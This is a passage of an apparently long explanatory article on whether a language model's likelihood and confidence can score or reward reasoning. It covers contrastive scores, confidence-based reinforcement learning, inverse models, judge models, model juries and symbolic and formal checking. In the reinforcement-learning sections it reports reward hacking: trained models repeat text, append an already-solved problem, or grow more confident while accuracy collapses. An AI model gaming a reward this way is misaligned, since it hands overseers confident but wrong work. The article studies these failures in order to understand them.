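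The experiments also disrupt all ten candidates in the same way. Shuffling could make every solution much less likely without changing which one ranks highest, so the selected answers could stay the same even if the score responds strongly to the disorder. A more direct test would replace one step of a valid solution with an invalid one in similar wording and check whether the score falls.

Not all the disruptions remove the logic, either. GPT-4o-mini was told to preserve the mathematical meaning and logical relationships when paraphrasing, so a score that measured validity perfectly should have been just as stable. A step such as "17 + 8 = 24" is also still visibly wrong when the steps before it are hidden.

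The results with the smaller scorer are better evidence for Kim and Kim's interpretation. A model with half a billion parameters can hardly check a hard logic problem, yet when it scored Llama's solutions to LogiQA, the selected answers were right 36.1% of the time, compared with 38.9% when Llama scored its own. Selection on LogiQA therefore seems to depend mostly on features that a weak model can recognise. Again, the missing baseline makes it hard to tell how well the selection worked.

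### Subtracting fluency

Kim and Kim propose a contrastive score that tries to isolate the links between steps. It subtracts part of the score that a solution gets when its steps are hidden from each other:

contrastive score = ordinary score − α × score with steps hidden

They usually set α to 0.5 and also hide the question in the second term. Suppose one solution has an ordinary log-likelihood of −0.20 per token, and −0.40 when each step is scored on its own. Another has −0.25 and −0.80. The ordinary score favours the first solution, but the contrastive score favours the second, by 0.15 to 0. The second solution's steps are harder to predict on their own, and the question and earlier steps raise their likelihood by more. With α = 1, the contrastive score is much like the correction that Holtzman and colleagues used for multiple-choice answers.

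But a step can depend on earlier steps without being right. After "17 + 8 = 24", the next step "24 × 2 = 48" is far more probable than it would be alone, so it gets a high contrastive score even though the first step is wrong. A solution that repeats itself could also score well, because the first occurrence of a sentence makes the second easy to predict.

The contrastive score mostly does no better than self-certainty. In an earlier version of the paper, it picked the right answer 39.1% of the time on undisturbed solutions, compared with 38.7% for self-certainty. It was ahead on three of the five question sets in that version, but is behind on all five in the latest one. Applying the subtraction to likelihood raised average accuracy from 33.7% to 34.5% in the earlier results.

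Kim and Kim also argue that the score's greater sensitivity to disruptions is a strength. In the earlier results, using the smaller scorer on GPQA-Diamond lowered the score's accuracy from 35.9% to 26.4%, while the accuracy of self-certainty fell only from 34.3% to 31.2%. A score that measures the links between steps should become less accurate when the scoring model is too weak to detect them. But the larger drop may instead occur because the difference between two unreliable scores is less reliable than either one.

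Subtracting more of the fluency term didn't help either. Accuracy changed little for α between 0.1 and 0.9, but at α = 1 it was lower than with plain self-certainty in all three models (28.5% versus 32.0% for Phi). Fluency may therefore carry some information about which answer is right, as it did for the textbook sentences in ARC.

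## What happens when likelihood becomes the reward?

Choosing among finished solutions leaves the model unchanged, but a developer can also use the same score as a reward to train the model. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The usual reward is 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. Answer keys are expensive to produce, and unsolved problems have none, so researchers have tried using the model's own probabilities as the reward instead.

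### Which rewards need a true answer?

| Reward | What earns a high reward | Needs the true answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A solution the model itself finds likely or certain | No |
| Low entropy | A solution with little uncertainty about each next token | No |
| Reference-answer likelihood | Reasoning after which the model finds the known answer likely | Yes |

A confidence reward can be length-normalised likelihood or self-certainty. A similar method takes a majority vote and gives a reward of 1 to every solution that reaches the most common final answer.

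Confidence and entropy rewards have much the same effect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the entropy reward directly minimises a model's average entropy and that, under simplifying assumptions, rewarding self-certainty or length-normalised likelihood also lowers it.

The reference-answer reward works differently. In *RLPR* (2025), Yu, Ji and colleagues let the model write its reasoning and an answer, then replace that answer with the true one, *y*\*, and average the probabilities of its tokens:

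*r* = (1/|*y*\*|) Σ P(token of *y*\* | question, reasoning, earlier tokens of *y*\*)

reward = *r* − *r*₀, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here *r*₀ is the same average without the reasoning, so the reasoning earns a reward only if it makes the true answer more probable. Yu and colleagues average the probabilities because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to a single token. If the tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 raises their geometric mean from 0.18 to 0.32, but raises their ordinary average only from 0.54 to 0.55. Neither version checks the reasoning steps, so invalid reasoning also earns a reward if it makes the true answer more probable.

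### How an update strengthens the leading answer

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. Let β be the strength of the penalty and *p* the probability of the majority answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what a majority-vote reward does to *p* if an update runs to its optimum:

new *p* = *p* × e^(1/β) / (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

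The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right. Suppose this factor is 2 and the model gives its majority answer a probability of 60% on each of two questions, an ordinary one that it gets right and an altered riddle. On the riddle, the majority answer is the familiar wrong one, and the right answer has the other 40%.

| | Start | One update | Two updates | Three updates |
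|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 60% | 75% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Accuracy, ordinary question | 60% | 75% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Accuracy, altered riddle | 40% | 25% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Average accuracy stays at 50% throughout, even though the reward rises steadily. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum, but He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and every update raises its probability, it eventually gets all of the probability.

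Rewarding the log-likelihood of the complete text can make a wrong answer overtake a right answer that began with the majority of the probability. With β = 1, a full update squares every text's probability and rescales, which gives the same distribution as power sampling with α = 2. In the earlier example of a right answer with ten wordings and a wrong answer with one, the right answer starts out 7 times as likely. After one, two and three updates, the ratio falls to 4.9, 2.4 and 0.58, so the wrong answer becomes more likely. A majority-vote reward would instead increase the right answer's probability.

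He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with length-normalised likelihood as the reward. They checked the answer the model gave when it always wrote the most probable next token. After training, this answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, whether it was right or wrong did not change, and the model only became more confident.

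### Gains without an answer key

Strengthening a model's existing preferences can still raise accuracy considerably. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems with self-certainty as the only reward. Before training, the model scored 67.3% on GSM8K and 54.4% on MATH500.

| Reward | GSM8K, 10 updates | GSM8K, final | MATH500, 10 updates | MATH500, final |
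|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 75.8% | 82.6% | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| Self-certainty | 81.1% | 79.2% | 61.8% | 61.2% |

Training with self-certainty worked almost as well as training with true answers, and it worked faster. But its results were slightly better after ten updates than at the end, whereas training with true answers kept improving the model. Self-certainty also raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on the true answers to the mathematics problems lowered it to 8.5%. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1%. That model had mostly produced gibberish in response to chat prompts, so it probably learned more about giving a usable answer than about mathematics.

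The reference-answer reward produced larger gains on a broader set of tests. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. Its average score on seven tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% when a rule-based program checked the answers. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the average rose from 35.6% to 42.3%, compared with 38.5% for the rule-based check. The reference-answer reward probably did better because rules often reject a correct answer in unexpected wording, whereas a model may still assign the reference answer a high probability after the same reasoning.

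In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) score only the tokens of the model's own final answer, by their average probability. They tested this on RewardMATH, which pairs each problem with one right solution and nine wrong ones from various models. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the right solution 27.1% of the time. Picking the solution with the lowest perplexity succeeded only 2.1% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The wrong solutions must often have been more predictable to the model than the right one, perhaps because of differences in style.

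The score worked less well on the model's own solutions to MATH500. Among 16 solutions, the one with the most confident final answer was right 72.2% of the time, only about a percentage point better than a single solution (71.2%). The solution with the lowest perplexity was right 55.8% of the time, and a majority vote was right 78.2% of the time.

Computing this score doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the training method that Du and colleagues build on it does. They sort the model's solutions into right and wrong, select the pairs with the largest differences in confidence, and train the model to prefer the right one in each pair. The first round raised accuracy at solving MATH500 problems from 71.2% to 75.0%, but the second lowered it to 71.4%, undoing nearly all of the gain. Accuracy on RewardMATH, which tests how well the model judges solutions, rose in both rounds, to 36.0%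 and then 38.7%.

### Gains that reverse

Zhang and colleagues used the same reward and training problems as Zhao and colleagues but followed several models for 80 updates. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 with self-certainty as the reward.

| Updates | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
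| 60 | 49.6% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% |

The base model improved briefly and then fell below its starting point, and the instruction-trained model declined from the beginning. Only the model with extensive mathematical training kept improving.

The base model's early gain was almost entirely a matter of format. Before training, it reached the right answer to 291 problems, but 31 of these answers were not in the required format and didn't count. After 20 updates it reached 289 right answers, all but one in the right format. After 40 updates it reached only 261. (The paper's summary column says 235, apparently because it swaps the totals for right and wrong answers.)

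One of their examples shows this happening within a single problem. Qwen3-1.7B had to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by *x*² − 1. Before training, it found the right answer, −13*x* + 3, but kept checking until it ran out of space. After 40 updates with an entropy reward, it gave the same answer in a short, clear solution. After 80 updates, the solution was still clear and used a valid method, but the model added up 5*x* + 7*x* − 12*x* − 8*x* − 5*x* and got −5*x* instead of −13*x*.

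He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 problems and tuning the settings for each reward separately. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Rewarding probability without length normalisation led to very short answers. Rewarding length-normalised likelihood or low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Accuracy declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates. He et al. also cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) as an earlier warning that a model can exploit a majority-vote reward without becoming more accurate.

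In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with self-certainty as the reward. Between updates 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In one solution from late in training, a model trained this way calculated that 284/2 = 142, then left 142 out of its list of divisors and repeatedly checked the incomplete list. Its self-certainty was higher than an earlier version's on the same problem.

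Using a fixed copy of the model to compute the reward doesn't prevent this kind of failure. When Zhao and colleagues tried it, the model learned after about 100 updates to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text raised the average certainty, but accuracy collapsed. They found training stable when the scoring model changed along with the model being trained, but the later studies show that this arrangement can fail too.

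Lu and colleagues had more success by rewarding fewer solutions. They rank the tokens of each solution by certainty and compare solutions at ten places in the ranking, from the most certain tokens to the least. A solution beats another if it is ahead in at least eight places, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. They exclude solutions that are too short.

With this method, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on its training problems fell only from 75.2% in the middle of training to 71.1% at the end, whereas it fell from 68.6% to 24.6% when average self-certainty was the reward. The model trained with this method finished with an average of 45.3% on 12 tests, up from 39.2% before training and slightly above the 43.8% it reached with true answers. So a collapse is not inevitable within a run of this length, but accuracy was still falling at the end, and the study's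 largest model had only three billion parameters.

### Training on likely solutions with wrong answers

*Shape of Thought* tests the value of likely text without using a reward. The experimenters trained models to imitate solutions written by people or by the larger Gemma-2-27B. They separated the larger model's solutions by whether the final answer was right. The table gives the best accuracy the two-billion-parameter Gemma reached on each test. Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, has no human-written solutions.

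| Training solutions | MATH500 | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, right answers | 17% | 29% | n/a |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% | 40% | 16% |
| Model-written, right answers | 23% | 38% | 36% |

Solutions with wrong answers were better training material than correct human ones. According to the paper, this was because the wrong-answer solutions were closer to what the small model would write anyway, and many of their steps were valid. The experimenters inspected ten of Gemma's wrong-answer solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also inspected ten that reached the right answer and found four fundamentally flawed.

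To test closeness separately, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. The small model's perplexity on the solutions fell only from 4.00 to 3.87, but accuracy on MATH500 rose from 17% to 20%. Paraphrasing may have helped in ways that perplexity doesn't measure, for example by making the steps easier to follow.

The deliberately flawed solutions give the clearest evidence that high likelihood is not enough. Before training, the small model assigned them about the same likelihood as the larger model's ordinary solutions, whether those had right or wrong answers. After training only on flawed solutions, it scored 8% on MATH500, compared with 23% after training on ordinary solutions with right answers and 19% on those with wrong answers. Likelihood therefore barely predicted which solutions would improve the model most. Right answers also mattered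 far more on Countdown, where a single wrong operation makes the result wrong, than on GSM8K.

Du and colleagues found that training Llama 3 8B on the correct solutions with the lowest confidence ratings produced a better model than training it on those with the highest. Other models had rated the solutions by confidence in the final answer. This doesn't directly contradict *Shape of Thought*, because confidence in an answer is not the same as the likelihood of the whole solution. It does suggest that a model gains little from solutions it can already predict easily.

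### When does confidence work as a reward?

He and colleagues conclude that confidence rewards help when a model's confidence already matches correctness and do harm when it doesn't. Most of the evidence fits this conclusion, which would explain why the mathematically trained Qwen kept improving, since likelihood tends to be more informative where a model is more accurate. The starting model also mattered in He and colleagues' own comparison, where the accuracy of a majority-vote reward stayed above 80% for a Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, but fell to nearly zero within 200 updates for a base model of the same size.

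A model that starts with high accuracy does not necessarily improve. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began 11 points ahead of the base model and still got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its low entropy, which left little uncertainty to remove. They mixed the parameters of the two models in different proportions and found that mixtures with higher entropy generally gained more. This fits the evidence that the early gains came mainly from finishing answers in the right format, which the instruction-trained model could already do.

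The condition also has to hold for the problems on which people will use the model, which may differ from the training problems. In one experiment, He and colleagues used a majority-vote reward to train a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became confident in its wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on two mathematics competitions improved. Training on so few problems seems to have changed the model's general behaviour only slightly, and greater confidence helped where its preferred answers were right. Training on 32 or 128 ordinary problems remained stable for 600 updates, but training on 512 or more led the model to exploit the reward.

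A model's confidence can match its correctness well at first and then stop doing so during training, as happened in Lu and colleagues' experiment, and the reward does not show when this happens. A developer therefore needs some problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. The reference-answer reward is less prone to this problem because it uses a true answer at every update. If the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, it assigns less probability to the right one, and the reward falls.

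## What tests a solution better than its likelihood?

A solution's likelihood depends on a model's prediction of what people would write, so a better test needs information from another source, such as labelled examples of right and wrong solutions, other models, or the rules of the subject. Familiar patterns can still cause errors in most of these tests, though usually at a different point.

### Scoring the reasoning given the answer

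A language model normally writes its reasoning before its answer. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trains a second model, called an inverse model. It receives the question and an answer, and learns to write the reasoning by which the first model would have reached that answer.

Ordinary likelihood training worked poorly because the inverse model tended to ignore the answer, and some of the reasoning it wrote led to a wrong answer. Korman thinks this happened because the reasoning is much longer than the answer. A model can predict most of the reasoning from the question and the preceding words, so using the answer hardly lowers the loss.

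Korman therefore added a second term to the loss. The first model writes 32 solutions to each question, and training keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong solution. If ℓ₊ is the average log-likelihood per token of the reasoning in the right solutions, and ℓ₋ is the same average for the wrong ones, then:

contrastive loss = max(*m* − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0)

total loss = ordinary loss on right solutions + λ × contrastive loss

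Both *m* and λ were 1. If the right solutions average −0.3 per token and the wrong ones −0.9, the difference is 0.6 and the contrastive loss is 0.4. The loss reaches zero only when the difference is at least 1. The inverse model learns from solutions labelled right or wrong, unlike Kim and Kim's contrastive score, which subtracts one likelihood from another without using labels.

To choose among solutions, Korman scores each one by the length-normalised likelihood that the inverse model gives its reasoning, given the question and the solution's own answer. This doesn't require the true answer. The table shows how often several methods picked a right solution out of 32 from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, counting only questions with both right and wrong solutions.

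| Selection method | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| First model's own likelihood | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Random choice | 56.1% | 63.8% |

On Countdown, the inverse model had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, its advantage was about five questions out of 472, which could be due to chance. It did better than voting when most of the 32 solutions were wrong (38.3% against 19.3%) but worse when most were right (92.7% against 99.7%).

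The form of the answer may explain the difference between the tests. A Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number. But having the full expression also makes the Countdown result less useful, because a few lines of code can check whether it uses the given numbers and equals the target, and that check would have chosen correctly every time. The inverse model helped little on GSM8K's school word problems, which have no such simple check.

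The inverse model can also learn to recognise something other than valid reasoning. The labels depend only on the final answer, so invalid reasoning that happens to reach the right answer counts as a good example. The model may pick up any other feature that right solutions share. Wrong Countdown solutions, for instance, are often long because the first model tries one combination after another. The inverse model must use more than length, since it beat a length-based rule by 96.2% to 83.5% when both examined about four solutions per question, but this doesn't show that it detects invalid steps.

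### Models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge whether a solution is correct. The model can work through the problem before it answers, so it can in principle find an error in a line that looks ordinary.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measure a judge's usefulness by supposing that the model solving the problem, the solver, keeps trying until the judge accepts a solution. If the solver is right in a share *a* of attempts, and the judge accepts a share *t* of right solutions and *f* of wrong ones, the improvement in accuracy is:

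gain = *at* / [*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*] − *a*

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of right solutions. Accuracy among accepted solutions rises to 81.8% if the judge also accepts 30% of wrong ones, but only to 69.2% if it accepts 60% of them.

Judges generally brought the largest gains when they checked solutions from other model families and the smallest when they checked their own. To find out why, Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' solutions were in content. The more a solver's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more often the judge accepted wrong ones.

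They repeated the analysis with the average log-likelihood per token that each judge gave to each solver's solutions. Some solvers write text that is easy for every model to predict, so they subtracted each solver's average across all judges, much as Holtzman and colleagues' correction removes the probability a wording would have had anyway. Judges again accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose text they gave a higher likelihood. The gain from judging fell as likelihood rose when the judge and solver came from different model families, but not when they came from the same one.

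These results compare pairs of models, not individual solutions, so they don't show that rewording a wrong solution to make it more likely would lead a judge to accept it. Similar models may also have the same gaps in their knowledge, so a judge might accept a wrong solution, however it was worded, because it would make the same mistake itself.

Judging helped more in mathematics and logic than on factual questions. Checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, whereas a completed Sudoku grid is far easier to check than to produce.

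Unfamiliar solutions cause a different difficulty. For *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Mao, Xu and colleagues collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems, and had models write another 224 to the same problems. Human experts marked both sets, and four leading models then marked them using the same scheme.

| Judge | Exact mark, model-written | Exact mark, students | Off by 2 or more, model-written | Off by 2 or more, students |
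|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four were less accurate on the students' work. The marking scheme was clear enough for people, since a second human marker gave the same mark to 82% of 50 sampled student answers and was never off by two or more marks.

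Mao and colleagues also measured how predictable the mistakes were to a separate model, Qwen3-8B. They split each faulty passage into steps and had the model predict the token after each step. A step's score is the highest probability that this prediction gives to any token in the step that actually followed, and a passage's score is that of its highest-scoring step. The average was 0.33 for model-written mistakes and 0.11 for students' mistakes. This score is not the likelihood of the passage, but model-written mistakes were also more predictable when measured by perplexity and when tested with two other models.

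When Gemini's mark was off by two or more, the most common reason was that it misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving credit for reasoning after a calculation error where the marking scheme gave none. It was also too lenient about gaps in the logic. So low predictability didn't simply make judges harsher. An unfamiliar solution may be hard to assess even for a judge who isn't inclined to reject it.

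It isn't certain that predictability causes the gap. The students' answers also went through handwriting recognition and translation, although the researchers removed answers with serious recognition errors. They rewrote 72 badly marked student answers in a standard style, and 88.9% of the marks were still off by two or more. When they rewrote the students' faulty steps in the same way, the average score fell from 0.11 to 0.06, meaning the steps had become less predictable. The rewriting therefore couldn't test whether more predictable wording would help. Whatever the cause, a judge that does well on model-written solutions may do much worse on people's.

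### When a model checks its own answer

A model can also judge an answer it has just given. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) asks small models whether their own multiple-choice answers are correct and uses the probability of "True" as a confidence score. The table compares this score with two kinds of likelihood on the harder part of ARC and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each figure is the percentage of the time that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, and guessing would give 50%.

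| Model and test | Length-normalised likelihood | Total likelihood | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ARC | 55.5% | 75.3% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B, ARC | 55.7% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Phi-2, ARC | 54.7% | 69.3% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B, ARC | 51.1% | 53.3% | 46.3% |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 59.3% | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 61.1% | 63.4% | 54.8% |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 59.0% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
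| DeepSeek distilled 8B, TruthfulQA | 61.4% | 57.8% | 49.4% |

The self-check worked well on science questions for three of these models, but total likelihood beat it every time on TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a popular misconception may well mark it correct when asked to check it. Phalod offers a similar interpretation but points out that the two tests differ in many other ways. The wording of the request also mattered. A different prompt raised Qwen 1.5B's self-check score on TruthfulQA from 54.8% to 62.0%.

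Each model gave only one answer per question, so these results don't show whether the self-check can choose between several answers to the same question. Lu and colleagues found that models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained almost nothing from judging their own solutions. These models often check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check may find few remaining errors. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

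### Agreement among different models

A majority vote over one model's answers favours the mistake that model makes most often. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tests a vote among different models instead. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Each member of a panel of Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 then solved the problem once, independently, and the panel's most common answer determined which of the 12 solutions to keep. The last column shows how often at least one of the 12 was right.

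| Test | Majority vote of the 12 | One model scores each solution | Panel | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The gain on AIME is six problems out of 30. Some of it could come from the other panel members being better at these problems than Qwen. But when Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from a single model of the same accuracy, the panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024.

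This is probably because different models make different mistakes. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Even 0.47 is high, presumably because all the models find the same problems hard. But if the models that fail on a problem give different wrong answers, the right answer can still win the vote.

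Liu derives a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on a wrong answer. Let *a* be the models' average accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors, *M* the number of models, and *s* the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the wrong answer that the others also tend to give:

share unanimous but wrong = *s*^*M* × Π over *j* from 0 to *M* − 1 of [(1 − *a*)*k* + *j*] / (*k* + *j*), with *k* = 1/ρ − 1

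For four models with 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, *k* is 1 and the product is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 0.19. All four are wrong on 19% of problems, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. They give the same wrong answer on 1.2% of problems if *s* is 0.5, and on 12.5% if *s* is 0.9.

The measured rate was zero on AIME, 0.4% on MATH500, 3.0% on GPQA, 4.0% on OlympiadBench and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where having only ten options makes identical wrong answers more likely. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH500, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

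Familiar patterns can cause these shared errors. In the unanimous mistakes on GPQA that Liu examined, the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit or linking an absorption line to its most common astronomical source. A panel would probably also do badly on the altered riddles in Fascendini and colleagues' study, since most of the models there looked for the same trick, which wasn't there. Because the panel compares only final answers, its agreement is no evidence that the reasoning in the chosen solution is valid.

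### Symbolic checking

Voting has another weakness when a question has several right answers, because they can split the vote. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug helps patients recover. Age affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, diet affects only recovery, and the drug works by lowering blood pressure. The researcher has to adjust for age and may also adjust for diet, but adjusting for blood pressure would remove the effect under study. If the researcher asks a model for a valid set of adjustments, "age" and "age and diet" are both right. If three of the model's eight solutions are "blood pressure", two are "age", two are "age and diet", and one is "nothing", blood pressure wins the vote even though half the solutions are right.

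Suppose *v* right answers share a total probability *r* equally, and one wrong answer has the rest. With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote whenever *v* > *r*/(1 − *r*). For example, if *r* = 0.6 and there are four right answers, each right answer has probability 0.15 and the wrong one has 0.4. A checker that recognises every right answer needs only one of them among the candidates, and eight samples contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.4⁸, or about 99.9%.

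Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, built a checker called CALVER for questions about cause and effect. The model must write each solution in six labelled parts, including the diagram of causes, the proposed adjustments and the answer. A program applies a fixed test to each part, such as checking whether the adjustments block every misleading connection in the diagram. It picks the solution that passes the most tests, without access to an answer key.

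Vaidya and colleagues compared CALVER with other methods on 1,111 sets of eight solutions, covering 126 problems that had more than one right answer. CALVER picked a right answer in 42.1% of cases. A learned reward model, which is trained to score solutions, did so in 30.5%. Using the solving model's own rating of its confidence, which is a judgement it gave about its solution and not the solution's likelihood, produced a right answer in about 30%. When the researchers removed CALVER's tests of causal validity and kept only its format tests, accuracy fell to 23.5%.

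CALVER's advantage in this experiment isn't surprising, because it used the same definition of a valid answer as the final marking. It could calculate whether an answer was valid, while the reward model had to estimate this. CALVER still missed some right answers that were available, perhaps because a solution with a valid answer can lose points for its format.

Other experiments kept the checking of solutions separate from the marking. In one, the models had to work out the causal diagram from a narrative, and CALVER checked each solution against that solution's own diagram. Accuracy was 50.9%, compared with 33.3% for a majority vote, although the models recovered the whole diagram correctly only about a third of the time. In another, the models translated logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers into formulas, and a program checked whether each answer fitted the formulas. For puzzles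 with four people, accuracy was 63%, compared with 26% for a majority vote.

In these experiments, a familiar pattern can mislead the model before the checker runs. If the model translates an altered puzzle as the well-known original, the checker will correctly confirm the answer to the wrong puzzle. Even a small omission can cause this problem. If the model's diagram leaves out the effect of age on recovery, the test will accept an analysis that adjusts for nothing.

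The tests can also be incomplete. In a set of numerical questions about whether an effect exceeded a threshold, 51 of the 585 solutions that passed all six tests were wrong. In 45 of the 51, the effect was so close to the threshold that the permitted rounding error could change the answer. The other six adjusted for the treatment itself. After the researchers added tests for both problems, none of the wrong solutions passed, and they proved that no wrong solution could pass if the diagram and data were correct.

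A program that can check an answer can sometimes calculate it as well. When the text stated the causes plainly, extracting one diagram and solving the problem directly was more accurate than checking each candidate (92.8% against 83.7%) on the problems where extraction produced a usable diagram. With narrative text, the two methods were about equally accurate. A reward model trained on CALVER's scores to imitate the checker worked less well, and chose answers no more accurately than a majority vote on the numerical questions.

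In *Eidoku*, Miya (2025) proposes rejecting steps that violate constraints from the context, however likely those steps are. Miya tested this only on 1,000 artificial two-step arguments designed to expose that kind of error.

### Formal proofs

Formal proof checking tests whole mathematical arguments. In a proof language such as Lean, the author writes the statement and every step of the proof in a form that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and what the author has already proved. It would reject "17 + 8 = 24" in any wording. A language model can therefore guess steps freely, because the probabilities it assigns them don't affect whether the kernel accepts them.

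This works for research mathematics as well as for exercises. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, with a Lean proof of the main result. According to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026), the work constructs spaces that are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

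Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended meaning. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. One can therefore give a valid proof that subtracting 5 from some natural number other than 5 gives 0, which is false for ordinary subtraction. Assumptions can also contradict each other, and then anything follows from them. In a proof that two spaces are not equivalent, a reader would also have to check that the formal definition of equivalence matches the one mathematicians use. If the definition were too strict, proving two spaces different could be easy and uninteresting.

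A familiar-looking statement can thus mislead the person or model who translates the problem, even though it doesn't affect the kernel's check. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof. But many questions, such as the one put to OLMo about the average industrial rent in Peterson, have no formal version, so a proof can't answer them.

### What each method can certify

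| Method | What it needs | What it can certify | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reasoning model | Training questions with known answers, and both right and wrong solutions to them | Nothing with certainty; a high score is evidence of a right answer | Learns features that merely accompany right answers; brought little on GSM8K |
| Another model as judge | A capable model, preferably from a different family | Nothing with certainty; the judge can examine individual steps | Accepts more errors from models like itself; marks students' work less accurately |
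| Model checks its own answer | One further question to the same model | Nothing with certainty; the score can show which answers to trust | Can repeat its own misconception; depends on the model, task and prompt |
| Agreement among models | Several models whose errors differ, and answers that a program can compare | That the models agree, which is evidence for the answer but not for the reasoning | Shared conventions and misconceptions; votes split among several right answers |
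| Symbolic checking | A formal version of the problem and a program for its rules | That the answer satisfies the rules the program tests | Wrong translation of the problem; missing tests |
| Formal proof checking | A formal statement and a complete formal proof | That the statement follows from the definitions and axioms | The statement may not say what was meant; many questions have no formal version |
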